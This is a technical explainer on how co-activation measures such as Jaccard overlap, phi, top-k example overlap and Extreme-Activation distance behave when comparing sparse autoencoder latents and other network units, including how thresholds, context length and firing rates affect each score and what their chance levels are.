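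The team used these rates to look for latents that behave like logic gates. If two earlier latents are each 99% necessary for a later one, both must be active in at least 98% of the cases in which it fires, which suggests an AND gate. For example, two latents in layer 1 each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for an Estonia latent in layer 2. GPT-3.5 labelled one of them as places in the Baltic region and the other as place names, especially in Estonia. If two earlier latents are each almost sufficient, this suggests an OR gate. A latent for the word "Life" fits this pattern, with one earlier latent for organisations with "Life" in their names and another for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

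These rates test only half of each gate. High necessity shows that the Estonia latent seldom fires unless both earlier latents do, but an AND gate would also fire whenever both are active. High sufficiency shows that either earlier latent is enough to predict the "Life" latent, but the "Life" latent might also fire in many cases where both are silent. Testing the other half of each gate requires joint counts of all three latents.

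### The threshold behind the score

Every Jaccard value depends on what counts as firing. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, counts any non-zero activation, as do Grandien and colleagues. Li and colleagues require an activation above 1. Clarke and colleagues use a threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 small to reduce noise.

Counting every non-zero activation can still involve choosing a threshold. Both studies that do this keep only the 64 largest activations on each input and set the others to zero, so a latent can count as inactive just because 64 others were stronger. Grandien and colleagues also note that an SAE's raw activations can include positive values beyond the top 64, and that it is unclear whether these mean anything.

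Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum activation, measured over 17.5 million tokens. They reject a fixed threshold because maximum activations vary widely between latents, so one latent might never reach a value that another almost always exceeds when it fires. The weakness of the 20% rule is that a single extreme token can raise a latent's threshold for all other tokens.

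A relative threshold can change the result for a pair whose strong and weak activations overlap to different degrees. The earlier pair that shares only ten strong tokens has an overlap of 0.005 if every non-zero activation counts. A threshold at 20% of the maximum removes the weak firings and raises the overlap to 1.

### The context behind the score

The score also depends on the choice of context. Clarke and colleagues count by token, while Li and colleagues count by block of 256 tokens. The table gives a small example with two latents, A and B, in four such blocks. Neither latent fires on any token omitted from the table.

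| Block | Token | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 90 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |

If any non-zero activation counts, A fires on four tokens and B on three. They share two of the five tokens on which either fires, so the overlap is 0.40. By block, A fires in all four and B in the first three, which gives 0.75. The other thresholds give different results:

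| Threshold | Jaccard by token | Jaccard by block |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Above 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Above 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| At least 20% of the latent's maximum | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the score by token, because it removes a shared weak firing, but raises the score by block, because it removes the only block in which A fires without B. No general rule therefore converts a score from one threshold to another, and two studies' values are hard to compare if they used different thresholds or if one counted tokens and the other counted blocks.

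Longer contexts also make firing sets larger. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, will fire in about 92% of 256-token blocks. Two such latents would overlap in most blocks even if they represented unrelated things. In real text, a latent's firings often come in bursts, so it fires in fewer blocks, but block counts are still better suited to latents rare enough to be absent from most blocks.

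### Using Jaccard to find counterparts

Jaccard is useful for matching latents when their decoder directions can't be compared fairly. Mendoza-Smith studies an SAE that saves memory by allowing each decoder direction only a few non-zero entries. In the sparsest version for Pythia-70M, each direction has 7 non-zero entries out of 512. The cosine similarity between such a direction and one spread evenly over all 512 entries can't exceed $\sqrt{7/512}$, or about 0.12, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens.

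For each restricted latent, Mendoza-Smith therefore finds the ordinary SAE latent whose firing set has the highest Jaccard overlap with its own. The restricted latent is "novel" if that overlap is below 0.1 and "shared" if it is above 0.5. Across 128,000 tokens, 3,424 of the 4,096 restricted latents were novel and only 22 were shared.

The restricted SAE seems to divide the model's activity differently from an ordinary one, but the difference is much smaller than the large number of novel latents suggests. When Mendoza-Smith compared two ordinary SAEs trained from different random seeds, 68% of latents were novel by the same rule. Rare latents also tend to get low scores, and the novel latents had a median firing rate of 0.82%, compared with 2.51% for the shared ones.

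### Using Jaccard to find redundant latents

Grandien and colleagues instead used Jaccard to find latents in one dictionary that might be duplicates. They trained several types of SAE, most with 6,144 latents, on the outputs of image models, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. For both, the context was a whole image, and the team built each hierarchy from 500,000 images and evaluated it on another 500,000.

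The team links a child latent to a parent if the parent also fires on images that account for at least 90% of the child's total activation. Latents with the same parent are siblings. To check that siblings belong together, the team compares the average content of the images that activate them most. Duplicate latents would do very well on this test, so the team also calculates the Jaccard overlap between siblings.

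In one type of SAE, about 1,700 of the 3,341 latents in the CLIP hierarchy (about half) and about 700 of the 1,976 in the DINOv2 hierarchy (about 35%) had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The team describes these latents as potentially redundant.

These figures come from an SAE design that learns to reconstruct each input at eight levels of sparsity at once, using from 64 latents to the whole dictionary, and they don't carry over to SAEs in general. The average overlap between siblings on CLIP was 0.320 for this design, compared with 0.024 for a standard SAE that always uses 64 latents.

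The overlap was concentrated in the lower levels of the hierarchy, where the concepts are narrower. For CLIP, the average overlap with the closest sibling rose from 0.065 at the top level to 0.485 at the next. Grandien and colleagues warn that at these lower levels it becomes hard to automatically distinguish very similar latents from redundant ones.

If two latents fire on the same number of images and have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5, each fires without the other on a third of its images, so deleting one could lose information. Two latents can also overlap this much because they share a parent, without any closer connection. Suppose a parent fires on 900 images and two children each fire on a random 600 of them. We would expect both children to fire on 400 images and at least one to fire on 800, an overlap of 0.5.

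Counting co-activation by image adds to the problem. One of the hierarchies in the study divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. A farmyard photograph that shows both birds could activate both the rooster and hen latents, and a count by image would not distinguish this from two latents responding to the same bird. Looking at images where only one of two sibling latents fires would be a better test of redundancy, since latents with different meanings should differ consistently there.

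## What does overlap of top-activating examples measure?

Researchers often work out what a feature responds to by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. The same lists can also serve to compare two features. Let $T_i$ be the $k$ contexts in which feature $i$ has its highest activations, and $T_j$ the same for feature $j$. The overlap of top-activating examples is the share of the two lists that they have in common:

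$$O_k = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

The main appeal of this score is that a person can read the shared examples. Reading twenty shared passages often shows what two features have in common, which a correlation of 0.8 does not. Lists of top-activating examples also work for rare features. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that activates only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has only about a 1% chance of including any of these mentions, but they would fill the list of the latent's strongest activations.

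### How it differs from Jaccard overlap

Top-$k$ overlap counts only the contexts where each feature fires most strongly, whereas Jaccard overlap gives every firing the same weight. Suppose two features fire in the same 10,000 contexts, but their strengths there are independent. Each context on one feature's top-100 list then has a 1% chance of being on the other's, so the lists share one example on average, and more than a third of the time they share none. Two features that both fire throughout restaurant reviews could behave like this if one fires most strongly on complaints about the price and the other on praise for the desserts.

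For such a pair the expected overlap is $k$ divided by the size of the shared firing set, so it rises with $k$. The earlier pair that shares ten strong tokens, while each feature fires weakly on 990 others, goes the other way:

| Pair | $O_{10}$ | $O_{100}$ | $O_{1000}$ | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10,000 contexts, independent strengths | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Ten strong tokens shared, 990 weak tokens each apart | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

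The pair with the higher overlap at $k = 10$ has the lower overlap at $k = 1{,}000$, so top-$k$ overlap is hard to interpret without knowing $k$. Computing it at several values of $k$ shows whether two features share only their strongest-activating examples or weaker ones as well.

If two features fire independently, and each fires at least $k$ times in $N$ tokens, their top-$k$ lists share $k^2/N$ examples on average. For lists of 100 examples from a million tokens, this is 0.01 examples. The single shared example in the restaurant case is therefore 100 times the number expected by chance, even though it is only 1% of each list.

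### Building the lists

Researchers also have to decide whether a list can include several examples from the same document or image. If the contexts are tokens, one long document that keeps repeating a word can take up many places on the list. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting up image-model units that respond to several concepts, allows several patches from the same image because different regions can show different concepts. For comparing two features, allowing only one example per document is usually safer, because otherwise a single document could produce most of the overlap.

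This rule also changes what counts as a shared example. The two Arabic latents that fire on the first and second tokens of the same characters would share few top tokens but could share many top documents.

Duplicate passages cause a similar problem. Web text contains many copies of the same licence or news report. If both features fire strongly on a passage that occurs 40 times in the corpus, their top-100 lists could share 40 examples that amount to one piece of evidence. Removing duplicates before ranking the examples leaves only one copy of the passage.

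The plain score also ignores the order of each list. One way to give more weight to the top is to compute the overlap at every depth from 1 to $k$ and take the average:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} O_m$$

Suppose one feature's top four examples are A, B, C and D, in that order. Two other features, with the lists A, B, E, F and E, F, A, B, each have a plain overlap of 0.5 with it. Averaging the overlaps at depths 1 through 4 gives 0.79 for the first and 0.21 for the second, because only the first list also begins with A and B. But averaging also gives a single odd input at rank 1 more influence on the score.

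### Features that fire too rarely or very often

A feature that fires in only 30 contexts can't fill a list of 100 top-activating examples. If a program fills the other 70 places with contexts where its activation is zero, and breaks ties by position in the corpus, two such features will usually get the same 70. Their overlap would then be about 0.7 even if they never fire together.

Leaving the places empty avoids this error, but then it is unclear what to divide by. Dividing by $k$ limits this feature's score to 0.3. If we divide by the length of the shorter list instead, a feature that fired only once gets a perfect score with every feature that has that context on its list.

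Lists of top-activating examples are sometimes short. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic descriptions of SAE latents, uses the ten sentences that activate each latent most. But it requires only one activating sentence per latent, so a description can be based on fewer than ten.

Ognev and colleagues use top-50 overlap to check whether a latent in their shared dictionary activates most strongly at the same text positions in different language models. On a sample of 300,000 positions, they include only latents that fire at least 50 times in both models of a pair, which leaves 21,123 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents.

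For rarer latents, they shorten the list to the top 15 positions. They find latents that fire only 20 to 99 times in 100,000 positions and have the same top 15 in all four models. One of these fires 50 times, so the shared positions cover 30% of its firings. For a latent that fires 20 times, 15 positions would cover 75%, and comparing the lists would be almost the same as comparing all the positions where the latents fire.

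A list of top-activating examples covers only a small share of a frequent feature's firings. Most latents in the shared dictionary have activations that correlate above 0.5 across models. These latents fired a median of 1,359 times in the 300,000 positions, so a list of 50 covers less than 4% of a typical one's firings. If a dense latent fires on 10% of a million tokens, a list of 100 covers 0.1% of its firings. Taking the top 1% of each feature's firings instead would give features with different firing rates lists of different lengths, and a short list could lie entirely inside a long one.

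### Top-50 overlap between language models

When each model chooses its latents alone, two models share a median of 31.5 of the 50 strongest positions for a latent in the shared dictionary. For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each model and paired every latent with its best-correlated counterpart in another model's SAE, which gave a median of 13.5. When they shuffled the latents 100 times among others with similar firing frequency, the overlap was 0.

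The most common token on a latent's list typically takes up only six of the 50 places, so the agreement is not just due to both models responding to one repeated word.

The results for SPARC, the earlier shared-dictionary design, show how much a median can depend on the firing filter. SPARC's median overlap is 0 when each model's active latents are selected separately. But in the three pairs of models that include Gemma, which uses only about a quarter of the dictionary, the median is between 32 and 34. Each of these pairs covers about 7,000 heavily used latents. The other three pairs each cover between 15,000 and 28,000 latents, many of which rarely fire, and their median is 0.

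A fairer comparison takes the 13,065 most-used latents from each method. The median is then 33 for the shared dictionary, 19 for SPARC and 13 for the separately trained SAEs. The shared dictionary still has the highest median, but SPARC no longer appears to fail completely.

### From shared examples to shared responses

Top-$k$ overlap counts an example only if it is on both lists. With lists of 100, an image that ranks 101st for a feature counts the same as an image that doesn't activate it at all. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, propose a more gradual measure for units of image networks, which they call Extreme-Activation distance. It works as follows:

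1. Rescale each unit's activations over a set of images so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Split the images into $n$ separate blocks of $d$ images. In each block, find the image that activates the unit most. This gives every unit $n$ examples.
3. Measure how strongly each of the two units responds, on average, to its own examples and to the other unit's examples. Write $\mu_j^i$ for the mean response of unit $j$ to the examples of unit $i$.
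4. Put the responses to each set of examples into a vector, and compare the two vectors by the angle between them:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j), \qquad d_{EA} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way. If neither unit responds more strongly to the other's examples than to an average image, the vectors are at right angles and the distance is 0.71.

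Using blocks reduces the influence of a single extreme image on how a unit is described. Such an image can come from another class. In the image classifier ResNet18, for example, the image that most activates the output unit for Siberian huskies belongs to the dogsled class. Larger blocks give more extreme examples, since the top image out of 500 will usually activate a unit more than the top image out of 50.

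The restaurant pair shows how this measure differs from counting shared examples. Suppose the 10,000 shared contexts are scattered among a million, which we split into 100 blocks of 10,000, and activation strengths follow an exponential distribution. Each feature then activates at about 5.2 times its mean firing strength on its own examples, and at about its mean firing strength on its partner's. The distance is 0.56, compared with 0.71 for unrelated features, so the measure detects some of the relationship even though the two sets of examples still share only one context on average.

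Ognev and colleagues used a similar test on 66 latents that seemed to belong to only one of their four models. For each latent, they took the 50 positions where it was most active in its own model, then checked whether it was also active there in the other models, using activations from before the strongest latents were selected. Of the 66 latents, 41 were active in at least one other model, 24 were active only in their own, and the remaining one had a weak response.

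### Agreement with WordNet

Bykov and colleagues tested their distance on the output units of image classifiers, because each unit has a known class. They compared the distances between units with four measures of how far apart the class names are in meaning. Three use WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific, and the fourth uses Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors learned from text. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over the four measures and over eight networks for each dataset.

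| Distance between units | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-Activation, responses of the whole layer | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Extreme-Activation, responses of the two units | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The version in the top row records how every unit in the layer responds to each set of examples, not just the two units being compared. Most of its improvement over Pearson comes from this extra information. With only the two units' responses, the improvement is 0.02 on both datasets.

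This small lead may be partly due to tuning. Bykov and colleagues chose the number of examples and the block size on ResNet18 to agree well with the same four measures, while Pearson correlation has no such settings. On ResNet18, Pearson scores 0.50 and the two-unit version 0.49. The experiment suggests that a few dozen strong examples per unit can carry about as much information about related classes as the activations on a whole dataset. It is less clear that this holds for SAE latents, which are much sparser than the output units of a classifier.

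### Stripes and watermarks

It can be reasonable for an image network to treat concepts as similar even when they are far apart in WordNet, so perfect agreement with WordNet would not be desirable. For example, the ResNet18 units for zebras and lionfish respond strongly to each other's examples because both animals have black and white stripes.

The units for brooms and safes are also unexpectedly close. Bykov and colleagues found four images that strongly activate both, and all four contain a watermark. The network has apparently learned to treat watermarks as evidence for both classes, presumably because watermarks were common in the training photographs of each.

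Both pairs have a small distance, but the stripes are part of the animals, while the watermarks have nothing to do with brooms or safes. No single number could have distinguished these cases, but a person can by looking at a few images.

### Comparing the words instead of the passages

Two features can respond to the same phrase and still share no top examples, especially if the phrase is frequent and many passages activate them almost equally. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the words that matter within each neuron's examples.

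One study built a graph for each neuron in a six-layer language model with 18,432 neurons, starting from the 20 passages that activate the neuron most. In each passage, a program finds the token with the highest activation and cuts the preceding text down to the shortest stretch that preserves at least half of that activation. It then masks the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones the neuron depends on. A second language model suggests replacements for those tokens, and the program keeps those that also preserve at least half of the activation. The graph shows the tokens that activate the neuron and the context tokens that must come before them. One neuron's graph, for example, has "except" as the activating token, preceded by words such as "everyone".

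Foote and colleagues then compared every pair of neurons, about 170 million in total. They found 60 pairs with more than 90% overlap in both activating tokens and context tokens. In one case, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 had identical graphs.

Two neurons with identical graphs may still behave differently, because the graphs are incomplete. In a separate test, Foote and colleagues built graphs from half of each neuron's top examples and used them to predict where the neuron would fire in the other half. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed firings and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.65 in layer 1 and 0.38 in layer 4. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to more abstract patterns, which a list of exact tokens captures poorly.

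*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares descriptions of features rather than the examples themselves. A language model reads the text snippets that activate a feature most and describes the feature in one sentence. It then picks the most closely related features from a catalogue of such sentences. This method can match features that never fire together, so it doesn't measure co-activation. A wrong description can also lead to a wrong match.

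### Do top examples misrepresent a feature?

All of these methods rely on the strongest examples being a good guide to a feature. They can be a poor guide if the corpus doesn't contain what the feature detects. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit in CLIP that responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* images, so the unit's top examples from ImageNet are the unrelated pictures that activate it most, and they don't reveal the concept. If another unit has some of the same pictures among its top examples, a researcher can learn little from the overlap about what either unit detects.

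A corpus can also make a complicated feature look simple. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that neurons in BERT, an early language model, can appear to encode a single simple concept when they encode something far more complex. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English. Foote and colleagues describe the result as showing that a neuron can have a consistent pattern in one dataset and activate on different concepts in another. Two such neurons could therefore share most of their top examples in an encyclopedia but none in a collection of novels.

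The obvious response is to repeat the comparison on another corpus. Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on educational web pages, then tested it again on Wikipedia and found essentially the same agreement between models. This is reassuring, but Wikipedia is also educational prose, so dialogue or computer code would be a harder test.

Another response is to generate the examples instead of taking them from a dataset. Bykov and colleagues start from random noise and adjust an image step by step to increase a unit's activation. For the CLIP unit, this produces recognisable *Star Wars* imagery. However, people generally find such images harder to understand than photographs, and distances based on them agree less well with the measures of word meaning. The average correlation for the whole-layer version drops from 0.50 to 0.40 on ImageNet and from 0.56 to 0.40 on CIFAR-100.

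Even with a suitable corpus, the examples that activate a feature most strongly may differ from the rest. *DUNE* relies on all the concepts of a polysemantic unit appearing among its strongest examples. This fails if one concept always activates the unit more than the others. If the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles fired more strongly on the city, its top examples could all be about Los Angeles. It could then overlap heavily with a latent for Californian cities and not at all with a latent for Greek philosophers, although it fires on both subjects.

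Preferring strong activations can also help, because a feature's weak activations can be mostly noise, as they are for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent. Including them would then make the comparison less accurate.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when a language model describes a latent from its top-activating examples, the description is concise and specific but misses many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range tend to be too broad. The study therefore tests each description on 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range. To compare two features, a researcher could similarly take ten examples from each tenth of one feature's range and record how often the other feature fires on them. This would show whether the two features fire together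 less often at weaker activations.

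## How much of a score is due to firing frequency alone?

A Jaccard overlap of one third can mean that two features fire together 500 times as often as they would by chance, or exactly as often, depending on how frequently each one fires. Firing rates also limit phi, because two features with very different rates can't get a high phi however closely they are related. Both effects follow from the firing rates $p$ and $q$, so a researcher can calculate them before counting how often the features fire together.

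### Chance levels

The chance level of phi is 0 at all firing rates, because its formula subtracts the expected joint count. Jaccard's formula has no such subtraction. If two features are independent, feature $j$ fires in a share $q$ of $i$'s contexts, just as it does everywhere else, and $i$ fires in a share $p$ of $j$'s contexts. Putting these two conditional rates into the earlier formula for $1/J$ gives the chance level:

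$$\frac{1}{J_0} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} - 1, \qquad J_0 = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that this is the exact average if each feature's probability of firing is the same in every context. Their proof considers only the contexts in which at least one feature fires. At least one feature fires with probability $p+q-pq$, and both fire with probability $pq$, so the probability that both fire in one of these contexts is $J_0$. The expected share of these contexts in which both fire is therefore $J_0$, however many there are. If there are none, Chung and colleagues set the score to $J_0$.

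If two features both fire at rate $p$, the chance level of their Jaccard overlap is $p/(2-p)$, or about half the firing rate when firing is rare. This is a negligible 0.0005 for latents that fire on one token in a thousand, and about 0.05 for latents that fire on 10% of tokens, the threshold for a dense latent in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Counting by block can raise it considerably. It is about 0.86 for two independent latents that each fire in about 92% of blocks, as in the earlier example.

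The chance level also rises if only one of the features becomes more frequent. For example, a feature that fires in every context has a Jaccard overlap of $p$ with any feature whose firing rate is $p$. A search for the best match to a feature can therefore favour candidates just because they fire often.

Top-$k$ overlap largely avoids this problem. Two features would share a fraction $k/N$ of their top-$k$ lists by chance, regardless of their firing rates, as long as both fire at least $k$ times.

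### Ceilings and floors

Firing rates also limit how high or low a score can go. Let $i$ be the rarer feature, so $p \le q$. The joint count is highest when $j$ fires in every context where $i$ fires. Both features then fire in a share $p$ of all contexts, and at least one fires in a share $q$, so Jaccard can't exceed $p/q$.

To find the limits of phi, let $r$ be the share of all contexts in which both features fire. In terms of rates,

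$$\varphi = \frac{r-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Setting $r = p$ gives the ceiling. If $p+q \le 1$, the features can also avoid each other completely, and setting $r = 0$ gives the floor:

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}, \qquad \varphi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

*Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives limits of the same form by noting that phi reaches an extreme when one cell of the two-by-two table is empty. Here are the values for some pairs of rates:

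| Firing rates | Jaccard by chance | Highest Jaccard | Lowest phi | Highest phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | −0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1 | −0.001 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In a corpus of a million tokens, the earlier sport and tennis latents would have the firing rates in the top row. The tennis latent never fires without the sport latent, yet their phi is only 0.10. That is the highest value possible at these rates, though it would look like a weak correlation in most settings.

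Phi is barely negative for rare latents that never fire together. Two latents that each fire on one token in a thousand, and never on the same token, have a phi of −0.001, almost the same as the 0 expected from unrelated latents. A researcher who sorts pairs by phi to find mutually exclusive latents will therefore find mostly dense ones at the bottom of the list.

These limits apply to phi but not to Pearson correlation on raw activations, because differences in activation strength can compensate for different firing rates. Suppose the tennis latent fires at strength 100 on each of the 100 tennis tokens, and the sport latent fires at strength 100 on those tokens and at strength 1 on its other 9,900. Their Pearson correlation is 0.995, although their phi is still 0.10.

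### Is a low ceiling a fault?

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue that the low ceiling makes phi unsuitable for measuring how strongly two events depend on each other. They use data from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died (1%), compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients (12%). This suggests a strong relationship between vaccination and survival, but phi is only 0.23. With these totals it couldn't have been higher than 0.28, because far more patients recovered than were vaccinated.

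According to Pohle and colleagues, phi measures how close two events are to being the same event. It reaches 1 only if neither event occurs without the other, which requires them to be equally frequent. They consider this useful for evaluating a classifier, whose predictions should match the true labels.

Searching for duplicate latents, or for a latent's counterpart in another model, resembles the classifier case. A low score for sport and tennis is correct for these searches, because neither latent could replace the other. The same score is misleading if a researcher wants to know whether the two latents are related at all.

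The ceiling can also affect which features end up in the same group. Pohle and colleagues analysed a 2018 survey of drug use among young Americans, in which 60% of respondents had tried alcohol and 1% had tried heroin. At these rounded rates, phi between the two can't exceed about 0.08. Phi mainly showed links between drugs with similar levels of use, such as alcohol and marijuana or methamphetamine and heroin, while measures without the ceiling also showed sizeable links between common and rare drugs. Clustering latents by phi or Jaccard could similarly produce groups that partly reflect how often the latents fire.

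Average phi values can also fall just because firing rates have changed. *MetaSAEs* compares an SAE trained to have less decomposable latents with one trained without this aim, and reports smaller absolute phi values in the first. Latents that almost never fire could have produced this result, since most of their possible partners would fire far more often. *MetaSAEs* measured firing rates in both SAEs over 35 million tokens and found no long tail of nearly silent latents. This rules out the most obvious artefact, but a wider spread of rates among active latents could still lower phi.

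### Three pairs with the same Jaccard overlap

Consider three pairs of features in a corpus of a million tokens. Within each pair, the two features fire equally often and share half of their firings, so all three pairs have a Jaccard overlap of one third. The log odds ratio in the last column is the natural logarithm of

$$\frac{n_{ij}\,(N-n_i-n_j+n_{ij})}{(n_i-n_{ij})(n_j-n_{ij})}$$

which compares the odds that $j$ fires where $i$ fires with the odds that it fires elsewhere. It is 0 for independent features. Lift is the joint count divided by its expected value.

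| Firings of each feature | Joint count | Expected joint count | Jaccard | Jaccard by chance | Lift | Phi | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two features with 500,000 firings each are independent. Each fires on half of all tokens and on half of the other's tokens, so their overlap is what chance would produce. For the two features with 1,000 firings each, sharing half their tokens is overwhelming evidence of a relationship, because chance would produce an overlap of only about one token.

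The correlation can even be negative. If two features each fire on 600,000 tokens and share 300,000, their Jaccard overlap is again one third. Independent features that fire this often would share 360,000, so the pair's phi is −0.25.

Phi separates the independent pair from the other two but gives those two similar scores, 0.50 and 0.44, although one pair fires together 500 times as often as expected and the other 5 times as often. Lift and the log odds ratio differ greatly between these two pairs. Whether that makes them better measures depends on what the researcher means by a strong relationship, because in both pairs each feature fires on exactly half of the other's tokens.

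### The full distribution of chance overlaps

The expected joint count is only an average. To judge whether an observed count is unusual, a researcher also needs to know how likely each possible count would be if the features were unrelated. The standard answer is the hypergeometric distribution, which Huygens already knew from a gambling problem in 1657. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, derive it by imagining balls in boxes. For features, the boxes are contexts and the balls are firings:

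1. Fix the $n_i$ contexts in which feature $i$ fires.
2. Scatter the $n_j$ firings of feature $j$ at random over the $N$ contexts, with at most one in each. There are $\binom{N}{n_j}$ ways to do this, all equally likely.
3. Count the ways that produce exactly $k$ joint firings. We choose $k$ of the $n_i$ contexts where $i$ fires, then place the other $n_j-k$ firings of $j$ among the $N-n_i$ contexts where $i$ is silent.
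4. Divide the number of ways in step 3 by the total in step 2:

$$P(n_{ij}=k) = \frac{\binom{n_i}{k}\binom{N-n_i}{n_j-k}}{\binom{N}{n_j}}$$

Suppose there are 10 contexts, $i$ fires in 4 of them and $j$ in 3. There are 120 ways to place $j$'s firings:

| Joint count | Ways | Probability | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

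The average joint count is 1.2, which matches $n_i n_j/N$. The average Jaccard overlap is 0.23, slightly above the 0.21 given by the formula for $J_0$, because the firing counts are now fixed instead of varying by chance. In a large corpus this difference is negligible.

An overlap of 0.40 might look like a sign of a relationship, but unrelated features would reach it a third of the time.

The derivation holds for any arrangement of feature $i$'s firings, including bursts, but it requires $j$'s firings to be scattered uniformly at random. Real features' firings often aren't, so for token counts the hypergeometric distribution can make an overlap look more surprising than it is.

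### Common and rare species

Ecologists face the same problem, with species in place of features and sites in place of contexts. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* compares Pearson correlation (which equals phi for presence-absence data) with Jaccard by testing all 844,350 pairs of 1,300 species of skin bacteria for significant association across 286 sites. It found that 14% of the pairs significant by Pearson were not significant by Jaccard, and 37.4% of the pairs significant by Jaccard were not significant by Pearson.

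Most of the disagreement between Pearson and Jaccard involved rare species, meaning those found at fewer than 10% of sites. Jaccard flagged many pairs that Pearson missed when one species was rare and the other lived at more than 20% of sites, while Pearson flagged many that Jaccard missed when both were rare. About three quarters of all pairs included at least one rare species.

The study attributes the disagreement to sites where neither species lives, which count towards Pearson but not Jaccard. This can't be the whole explanation, because when $N$, $n_i$ and $n_j$ are fixed, both scores rise with the joint count, so testing them against the same hypergeometric distribution would flag the same pairs. The disagreement must therefore come from the study using different significance tests for the two scores. Ecologists don't have to choose between Pearson and Jaccard to decide whether an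 overlap exceeds chance, because they can test the joint count directly, given the firing counts.

A numerical example in the study shows why empty sites, where neither species lives, matter. Two species share 100 sites, while one lives alone at 45 and the other alone at 65. Their correlation (phi) is −0.19 if there are 10 empty sites and 0.43 if there are 200. Jaccard is 0.48 in both cases, but its chance level falls from 0.54 to 0.23, so phi correctly changes sign as the overlap goes from below chance to above it. For SAEs, this means that adding text on which neither feature fires can turn an apparent tendency to fire separately into a tendency to fire together.

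The study also criticises an older significance test for Jaccard that assumes every species lives at half of all sites. Under this assumption, unrelated species should have a Jaccard score of about one third, like the pair of features with 500,000 firings each. The test can therefore make unrelated species seem to attract each other if they are common, or avoid each other if they are rare. It would treat nearly all unrelated pairs of SAE latents as mutually exclusive. Of 41 publications that cited the older test, ten used a faulty null model to judge significance.

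### An index based on odds

Five years later, three of the same researchers proposed an alternative to Jaccard. Mainali and colleagues' affinity index, $\alpha$, supposes that one species occupies a site with probability $p_1$ if the other species is present and $p_2$ if it is absent:

$$\alpha = \log\left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \Big/ \frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)$$

The log odds ratio $\alpha$ can be estimated by multiplying the hypergeometric probability of each joint count $k$ by $e^{\alpha k}$, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and finding the $\alpha$ that makes the observed count most likely. In the example with 10 contexts, a joint count of 2 gives an $\alpha$ of 1.43, compared with 1.61 when calculated directly from the table. The two estimates are nearly the same for large counts.

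Replacing Jaccard with the new index, $\alpha$, reversed a published conclusion about plants on 16 islands of the Tuscan Archipelago. An earlier study had used Jaccard to compare each island's plants in 1830–1950 with those in 1951–2015, and found that isolated islands had more stable plant communities than well-connected ones, contrary to a long-standing theory. When Mainali and colleagues repeated the analysis with $\alpha$, stability fell with isolation, as the theory predicts. They attribute the earlier result to differences in the number of species on each island, which affect Jaccard but are not supposed to affect $\alpha$.

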